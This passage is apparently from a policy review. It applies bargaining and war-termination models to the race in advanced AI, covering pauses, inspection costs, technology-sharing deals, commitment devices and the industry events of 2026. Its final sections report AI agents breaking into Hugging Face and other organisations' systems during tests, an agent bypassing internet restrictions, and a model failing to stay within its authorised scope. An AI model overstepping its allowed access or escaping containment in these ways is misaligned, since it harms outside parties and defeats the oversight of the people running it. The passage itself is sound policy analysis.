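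Delaney lists weakening nuclear forces as one route to a decisive advantage but does not explain how AI would overcome these countermeasures. Fearon therefore seems to have the better argument where both rivals have well-protected nuclear weapons. If he is right, a laggard such as China would keep enough power to resist demands that threatened its survival and would have less to fear from a deal that left the United States ahead.

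But nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state might lose. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army seize less important territory, and a nuclear arsenal cannot protect a country's export markets. He also expects states to strengthen their nuclear forces if AI seems to threaten them, which brings its own dangers. Laboratories have no such deterrent. They can sue each other, but courts will not enforce an agreement that antitrust law forbids.

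Governments will also act on beliefs that may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might attack because it fears its rival is close to a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI can do for its armed forces, though he recognises that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

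In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war to be unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, the leader may be more likely to attack than the laggard. Commitment problems could still prevent a deal without causing a war, because a laggard that distrusts the leader can keep racing instead of attacking.

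### Pausing, withholding and slowing down

The value of a promise to stop depends on what the racers stop doing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of using a model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Stopping development removes only the second danger. The table roughly compares the options.

| What the racers do | Danger that remains | How quickly one could reverse it |
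|---|---|---|
| Stop training stronger models | Accidents with existing models and misuse of them | Within days, if the chips and staff are still in place |
| Train stronger models but don't release them | Training, theft and use inside the company | Almost at once, because the model already exists |
| Keep training, but more slowly | Training and use, spread over more time | Immediately, and rivals might not notice for months |

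Withholding a model is probably the weakest form of restraint, since the laboratory keeps its progress and may use the model to speed up its own research. A slowdown gives safety researchers more time at each level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the dangers of each level for longer, so it reduces the total danger only if the safety research is productive enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for a few weeks in 2026. Pauses like these are easy to undo. A lab could make a stop harder to reverse by selling its chips, breaking up its research teams or deleting its strongest model.

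*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, treats every stop as final, so a firm that has stopped keeps its technology but can never improve it. If one firm stops after two years and the other after five, the first has to compete with technology three years older for as long as the contest lasts. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so the first firm's early stop makes nobody safer unless its example leads the other to stop sooner.

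A firm that stops permanently solves its commitment problem, because its rival need not fear a sudden restart. But it can no longer punish a rival that keeps going. If the pause is reversible, each firm can threaten to resume, but hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's other model.

### How long a pause can last

The AI Futures Project has proposed a reversible pause in its Plan A. As Gan summarises the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing capacity, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited facilities and must make their research transparent.

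Gan asks how long each country would have to respond if the other cheated. In his main example the follower is six months behind the leader and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source dries up as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. When the follower's own research speed $a$ is constant and it picks up a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month, an initial gap of $G$ takes

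$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months to close.

This would give the leader a year to notice cheating and restart. But companies keep installing chips during the pause, and in the example computing capacity doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to use. After 24 months, the follower could close the same gap in under six months. Powell's problem reappears, but it is harder to see because the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

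Whether inspections can prevent cheating depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5 to a country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are racing again. With a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it gets by complying. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation. But as the time to respond shrinks, they have to work faster to keep the chance at 32 percent, which makes inspections more expensive.

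| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperation after paying for inspections | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

After 18.9 months, inspections strict enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth, so the countries would rather race. Halving the cost of inspections would extend this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall to 10.9 months.

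Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which raises the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months. None of these changes alone brings the agreement close to Plan A's five years. In the model, the countries could keep the agreement from reaching its time limit by freezing their stock of chips as well as their research, but companies would then have to give up growth in the computing they sell to customers.

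Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the original cost of inspections, but halving that cost would make one possible.

Gan chose the values of cooperating, racing and cheating for illustration and does not claim to predict how long a treaty would last. The result depends heavily on these values, which imply a milder danger than the 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario. With the scenario's risks, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused even if it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing less deadly, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the threat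 is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

It is also unclear how much a racer would gain by cheating successfully. In Gan's calculations, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone, because its research is much slower. Cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack or extract concessions.

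### What inspectors would have to see

Gan's cost of inspection covers resources such as staff and equipment. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the exposure of secrets is the bigger problem. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost identical and the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who looked closely enough to detect a violation would also learn secrets that had nothing to do with the agreement.

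Nuclear inspections avoid much of this difficulty because a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check an AI system, inspectors might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think it is fundamentally flawed to propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

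If they are right, Gan's limits are too generous. If the secrets a country lost in each additional inspection hurt it as much as the money it spent, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost of inspections. In Gan's main example, the agreement would then never start.

Miles Brundage, whose warning about speed appears in the same collection, is more hopeful about checking the largest systems. A chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, and few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could try to account for nearly all of a country's computing. Special hardware might confirm that a data centre had followed the rules without revealing anything else. He accepts that outside observation alone probably won't show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, or whether it is following the rules. He also notes that past arms control agreements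 took years of research and negotiation.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Vaynman and Volpe's objection is most convincing against a limit on military AI, because inspectors would have to tell military systems from civilian ones. A pause in all frontier training would cover both, so inspectors would instead have to tell training from ordinary use, which is a narrower task. They would also find it hard to detect a better algorithm, which would let a country get more out of its declared chips.

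Vaynman and Volpe would rather keep later restraint possible. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would mark military AI systems, for example with watermarks or separate hardware, so that others could recognise them. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. The cartel could make some future limits easier to verify, but it would not slow the race in the meantime.

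### Trading technology for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager's preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) asks whether a similar exchange could prevent an AI race. The laggard would stop pursuing the most powerful AI, and the leader would share some of its less advanced discoveries.

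Paying the laggard to stop would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could keep the money and go on racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its promise.

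In Stafford and Trager's model, each side can pay to do research in each round, with some chance of a useful discovery and some chance of an accident that harms both. Nobody knows which discovery will lead to transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts its own research, both race from then on. The agreement also prevents accidents, because the laggard uses only technology that the leader has already tested.

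Whether both sides accept depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the winner of the race gains 1 in every later round and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

A laggard only one discovery behind has a good chance of winning and prefers to race, while a leader three discoveries ahead feels safe enough to keep its knowledge to itself. Only a gap in between can prevent a race, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary AI advances are so profitable that a laggard would do research however far behind it was. When those advances are less profitable, a large gap can also prevent a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares technology to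 avoid accidents from the laggard's research. When they are too profitable, no gap prevents a race.

Higher stakes can make the exchange easier. A leader with more to lose will take even a small chance of defeat seriously, and may agree to share even when it is further ahead. Policies that widen the gap can make the exchange harder. If US controls on chip exports put China too far behind, American leaders might see no reason to offer anything.

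Nobody knows how many discoveries a lead of several months represents, so it is hard to say whether the actual gap is in the right range. The exchange seems easier to verify than a complete pause. Stafford and Trager show in extensions of the model that the exchange can survive when neither side can observe the other perfectly. Small-scale cheating by the laggard may do little harm, and large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others could probably see.

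But the exchange ends when the laggard most needs protection. The leader does not share the final discovery, and in the model neither side can act after that discovery is made. The laggard accepts this because it would probably have lost anyway and has received useful technology in the meantime. If it expects the winner to threaten its survival, it will also want assurance about how the winner will behave.

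### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could provide such an assurance. They identify two difficulties beyond the usual suspicion between rivals. A penalty that would restrain the United States today may do little to restrain it once AI has made it far richer and more powerful. And even if its promise is sincere, its intentions may later change, because new leaders take office and power may alter the ambitions of current ones.

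A gesture that requires a large sacrifice can even mislead rivals. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 2 to the United States, and an aggressive US government would later gain another 10 by using its advantage to crush its rivals. To prevent the war, a restrained government would sacrifice up to 2 and an aggressive one up to 12. An aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that a restrained one would, so the gesture cannot show which kind of government is in power.

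A deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its promise could work better. If the deposit were worth 11, even the aggressive government would lose more by breaking its word than the 10 it would gain. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

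They recognise that a large enough deposit may be politically impossible, and that a country with a decisive advantage might take it back by force. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the deposited chips at the first sign of an attack. The United States would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

Patell and Guest also consider making abuse technically impossible. Developers might train AI systems to refuse to help destroy another state, or engineers might build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Nobody can currently make an AI system reliably refuse every request of a certain kind. Rivals would have to confirm that the limits worked, that no one had removed them, and that the United States had no secret system without them. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor.

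More ordinary steps, such as regular diplomacy or a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force, would require less sacrifice and reveal less. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of them would reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to abuse it. Few governments are likely to be certain of either. A rival that doubts such an advantage is possible, or expects it to last only a few years, needs much less reassurance, so several weak measures together might be enough to prevent an attack. Persuading the same rival to stop racing would be harder, because it would have to trust the United States with its commercial and military position as well as its survival.

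## What wars and the AI race of 2026 show

If rivals learn from fighting, informative battles should bring their demands closer together. The rivals should settle once they broadly agree on how the war would end, and any offers they make before then should change with the results of battles. Nobody can observe a wartime government's beliefs directly, so political scientists mostly study what governments do after they win or lose battles.

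A war that ends after a string of defeats does not prove that anyone learned from them, because the losing side may have known its enemy's strength all along and run out of soldiers. *Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) also distinguishes two kinds of learning. If both sides start too optimistic, each informative battle brings their estimates closer, and the war should become steadily more likely to end. If one side was only bluffing about its will to fight, it should give up after a few battles. Any war that continues is then between states that would have fought even with complete information, so the chance of peace should fall after an early peak. Fearon and Jin's model would produce a third pattern, in which the chance of settlement falls and then rises.

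Ramsay tested these ideas with the US Army's data on twentieth-century battles and reports results that fit many of the usual claims. But the data are patchy, with more than twenty battles on Okinawa and only one from the Winter War between Russia and Finland. They also leave out naval battles, so their last battle of the Russo-Japanese War is Mukden, which ended in March 1905, rather than Tsushima in May.

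### What governments do after defeats

For *Learning from the Battlefield*, Weisiger (2016) collected data on when each country's soldiers died in every war between states in the Correlates of War, a standard database of conflicts. This let him track how each side fared during a war, rather than only compare whole wars. He concludes that a settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, and that a country is more likely to make concessions when its battlefield results have worsened. A short burst of unusually heavy fighting does not make a settlement more likely.

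The finding about short bursts helps distinguish learning from suffering as reasons to settle. An exceptionally bloody month in which neither side gains much should make governments more willing to stop if they settle mainly because war hurts, but should make little difference if they settle because of what they have learned. The effect of extensive fighting fits either explanation, because long wars exhaust the combatants as well as teaching them.

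Weisiger also finds that a government sometimes changes its mind by changing its leader, especially in autocracies. New leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began are more likely to take office when it is going badly, and more likely to end it. Slantchev, reviewing two books on how wars end, warns against assuming that such a change caused the peace. A country may replace its leader because enough people have already decided that the old policy has failed.

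Learning through fighting seems to explain short wars best. According to Cornell University Press's summary of Weisiger's *Logics of War*, leaders who expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties, which prepares the way for a negotiated peace. The longest and most destructive wars need a different explanation.

### Wars that continue after the odds are clear

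Reiter (2010) accepts in *How Wars End* that mounting losses and fading hopes of victory push a government towards peace, but only if it trusts the enemy to keep the peace afterwards. A government that fears a later surprise attack may fight on despite its losses until the enemy surrenders unconditionally. If it wins, it can occupy the enemy's territory or replace the enemy's government, so that the enemy can no longer break a peace agreement.

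The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 is an extreme example. Francisco Solano López, Paraguay's president, attacked Argentina and Brazil because he feared they would cut his country off from the sea. The war killed about 70 percent of Paraguay's population and ended only when López died in battle. According to *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min's study of wartime diplomacy, the two sides never negotiated, though by the end they could hardly have doubted which was stronger.

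Reiter's evidence is a set of detailed case studies, including the American Civil War, the Korean War, and parts of the Second World War. He counts about a quarter of the wars between 1815 and 1992 as absolute, meaning that one state conquered another or imposed a new government on it. The other three quarters are awkward for a theory in which total victory is the surest cure for mistrust. Reiter suggests four reasons why a government might accept less:

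- It loses hope of ever winning.
- It expects the cost of continuing to rise sharply.
- It captures territory that makes the enemy less able to attack again.
- A third party guarantees the peace.

Slantchev finds these reasons plausible but asks why the states have to fight first. They could have foreseen the costs, divided the territory or found a guarantor before the war. Only the loss of hope seems to depend on the fighting itself, and this brings the explanation back to learning.

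Reiter's account of Korea also shows how hard it is to establish motives from a single war. For the last 15 months of the war, only the treatment of prisoners prevented a ceasefire. In Reiter's view, the United States refused a full exchange because it would have returned many more soldiers to the communist side, which might then have been strong enough to break the peace.

Slantchev knows of no evidence for this. Elizabeth Stanley, in *Paths to Peace* (2009), argues that President Truman had publicly committed himself to letting prisoners choose whether to go home and could not back down, and that Stalin, who benefited from the war, kept China fighting until he died in March 1953. Slantchev outlines a simpler possibility, that Mao had domestic reasons to continue until President Eisenhower took office and threatened to extend the war to China. All three accounts fit the main events. Slantchev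 thinks that theories this general leave researchers too free to read history however suits them.

### When talks end wars

Min's data allow a more direct test of whether diplomacy follows the results of battles. The data cover more than 1,700 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, according to his recorded talk, UCLA Burkle Center's *Words of War*. He counts a day as negotiation only if official representatives exchanged proposals. Even in wars that end in a settlement, the sides may talk very little. Russia and Japan, for example, began their only talks when 95 percent of their war was over.

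For each day of a war, Min estimates how the battles of the previous 60 days affect the chance that talks will begin, or that existing talks will end the war. The table shows the effect of making those battles one unit more one-sided on his scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that talks begin | +15% (+7% to +24%) | +9% (−12% to +35%) |
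| Chance that talks end the war | +27% (+11% to +45%) | +122% (+18% to +316%) |

The effects multiply, so three extra units would roughly double the chance that talks ended a pre-1945 war. In that period, governments tended to start talking once one side was clearly winning, and clear results also helped the talks succeed. This is close to what the learning models predict. After 1945, clear results no longer reliably predicted when talks would begin but still helped them succeed, though the size of that effect is very uncertain.

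The balance of all battles since the start of the war has little effect on talks in either period. This is odd under the simplest models of how governments update their beliefs, in which an old battle counts as much as a recent one. Governments might reasonably give recent battles more weight if armies change during a war, or they might just have short memories. After 1945, however, sides that have fought more battles are less likely to start talking, but any talks they hold are more likely to succeed, which is consistent with Weisiger's finding about extensive fighting.

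Min also finds that a clear trend in one side's favour predicts talks much better than a stalemate that is painful for both sides, contrary to the popular idea that such a stalemate makes a war ripe for negotiation. If the same is true of AI, closely matched laboratories that keep overtaking each other may find it harder to settle than a clear leader and laggard would.

### When talks are a tactic

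Min attributes the change after 1945 to outside pressure. The United Nations and other institutions made it easier for third parties to push governments into talks, whatever was happening on the battlefield. Combatants negotiated on 11 percent of war days before 1945 and on 28 percent afterwards. Third parties prompted 27 of the 116 periods of talks in the earlier wars and 49 of the 73 in the later ones.

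Two wars involving Turkey illustrate the difference. In 1897, with little outside pressure, Greece and Turkey did not negotiate until the Turks had clearly shown their superiority. In Cyprus in 1974, outsiders kept the two sides talking almost constantly, but they settled only after Turkey had made major territorial gains.

When the combatants arrange talks themselves, the odds that the war will end by the next day are about 12 times as high as on a day without talks. When outsiders press them to talk, the odds are less than three times as high. Governments that seek talks on their own probably already want to settle, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that mediators do harm.

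Min finds little sign that mediators choose the most difficult wars, which would make their record look worse than it is. Half of the 151 third-party efforts in a dataset covering 1945 to 1999 came in the first third of the war, often before the combatants had learned much about each other. Third parties were also no more likely to step in when the stakes were higher or more states were fighting.

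Only 52 of the 189 periods of talks ended in peace. Min argues that governments often entered the other talks insincerely, to gain time or political support. In 1849, France negotiated with the Roman Republic while moving its troops to higher ground for a siege. Louis-Napoleon, the French president, also wanted to distract attention from a badly fought war before elections at home. In October 2022, Ukraine rejected a Russian call for talks because it suspected that Russia wanted time to find more soldiers and prepare an offensive. Min reports that Russian sources later confirmed this suspicion.

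Talks can change the contest even if they fail. Min finds that after unsuccessful talks, the fighting tends to go better for the side that was attacked, probably because the talks give it time to recover from the initial attack. But in Powell's and Slantchev's models, exchanging offers does not itself change either side's strength.

The frequency of insincere negotiation is hard to estimate. In his statistical work, Min assumes that talks were sincere if they ended the war and more likely to be insincere if they did not, so the statistics are not independent evidence of intent. His evidence from archives and memoirs is more convincing. During the Korean War, for example, both sides at times privately acknowledged negotiating without intending to settle.

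The record of wars therefore supports the idea that clear results make a settlement more likely, but gives much less reason to treat an offer to talk as a sign that someone has learned something. This matters for the AI race because there was a lot of talk in the second half of 2026.

### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

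Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Competitors and governments learned that neither company could reliably keep its agents within the limits of a test. This was mainly information about a shared danger, since an agent that escapes from one laboratory could harm the others too. The incidents also showed that the agents were good at hacking. But the incidents were poor evidence of who was ahead, because they depended on mistakes in each company's tests as well as the strength of its models.

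Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It had also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. On 3 September it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

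Neither company publicly made its pause conditional on what the other did, so the pauses were not offers. Each would have had reason to repair its safeguards even without competitors. The pauses also did not stop progress for long, as Anthropic's three unreleased models showed.

The incidents could still have made a settlement more attractive. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh, if both firms raised their estimates of the yearly risk of disaster from 1 to 3 percent, they would have a reason to slow down together even if they learned nothing about each other's strength. Each would still slow down only if it expected the other to.

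### The appeals and agreements of September

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, might have helped create that expectation. It proposed admitting evaluators, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, but Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same, which was the closest thing to an exchange of concessions in these months. Admitting evaluators could make later promises easier to check, but it did not require either company to give up any of its lead.

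Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. Fudenberg and Koh report that by 24 September more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The letter showed widespread concern about a common danger, but its signatories could not commit the laboratories to anything.

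On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run and, by 25 September, had announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

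News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Rivals could conclude that OpenAI had a newer model but was struggling to control it. That might make them more worried about their own models, or more hopeful of overtaking OpenAI. OpenAI evidently continued the series, because Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates included a GPT-6.2 Astra.

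The United States and China also began to discuss the dangers. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could help both governments learn about accidents sooner, but it would not limit how fast either developed AI.

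Four days later, six companies signed the White House accord. It provides for controls, audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg had questioned the need for a slowdown, so signing was weak evidence of how much restraint a company would accept.

The table summarises what others could learn from each event.

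| Date in 2026 | Event | What others could learn | Mainly about | Binding offer to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Agents enter outside systems | Two leading laboratories cannot reliably contain their agents | Common danger | None |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work | Both will accept a short delay to repair safeguards | Common danger | None |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and the replies | Several leaders publicly favour pacing | Willingness to cooperate | None, though two companies promise to admit evaluators |
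| By 24 September | Open letter | Many computer scientists want the means to slow down | Common danger | None |
| 25 September | OpenAI's broader pause | Its earlier repairs were not enough | Common danger | None |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue announced | Both governments are willing to discuss AI | Common danger | None |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI has a newer model that it cannot yet control well | Common danger and relative strength | None |
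| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies will accept voluntary controls | Common danger | None |

The events provide little evidence about whether offers change with relative strength, because nobody publicly stated terms that could become more or less demanding. Even when OpenAI suggested a common measurement of progress in November, it did not publicly propose a pace.

The models suggest that if uncertainty about a shared danger had been the only obstacle, the laboratories would have agreed quickly once the danger became clearer. They did not, which is consistent with other obstacles such as antitrust law, mistrust and different views of the danger. It may also be that the incidents changed the laboratories' estimates of the danger little.

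### Other reasons for restraint

The companies may have acted because they learned about the danger, but they were also under public and legal pressure. By 11 September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several laboratories. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incidents cannot have been the only source of pressure.

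Min's findings suggest that outside pressure leads to talks more often than to agreements, at least in war. The White House accord fits this pattern, since the companies made public promises that did not require them to slow down. Outsiders probably have less influence over the United States and China. Third parties prompted 20 percent of the talks in wars that involved a major power, compared with 59 percent in wars between smaller states.

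Some companies may also have hoped to influence regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A laboratory that already had evaluators and a large safety team might find such rules easier to meet than a new competitor would.

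Ordinary commercial caution explains the pauses well, because an agent that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and may frighten away customers. Each company paused after its own failures, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on its own schedule. Caution explains the essay less well, because an antitrust lawsuit followed it. But Anthropic filed to go public six weeks after the essay, and may have thought a reputation for safety would help the offering.

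Anthropic kept training new models during the months when Amodei appealed for pacing, but this does not show whether the appeal was sincere. A suspicious rival might see it as insincere, since a laboratory could call for restraint to win public support or to persuade others to slow down while it caught up. Yet a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might also keep training until its rivals agreed, because it would lose ground by stopping alone.

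These explanations can all be partly true, and one sequence of events cannot show how much each contributed, because nobody can observe the same autumn without the incidents or without the investigations. The public also does not know what the companies believed about one another before July, or what they may have offered in private. The lack of a settlement is only weak evidence against the learning models, since more than 70 percent of the periods of talks in Min's data failed to end the war.

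Better evidence may come from documents. Min could identify insincere talks in Korea because the participants left private records of what they intended. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation and the subscribers' lawsuit might eventually uncover similar records from the laboratories. Messages from before and after July could show whether executives changed their minds about the danger or their rivals, or were mainly worried about publicity.
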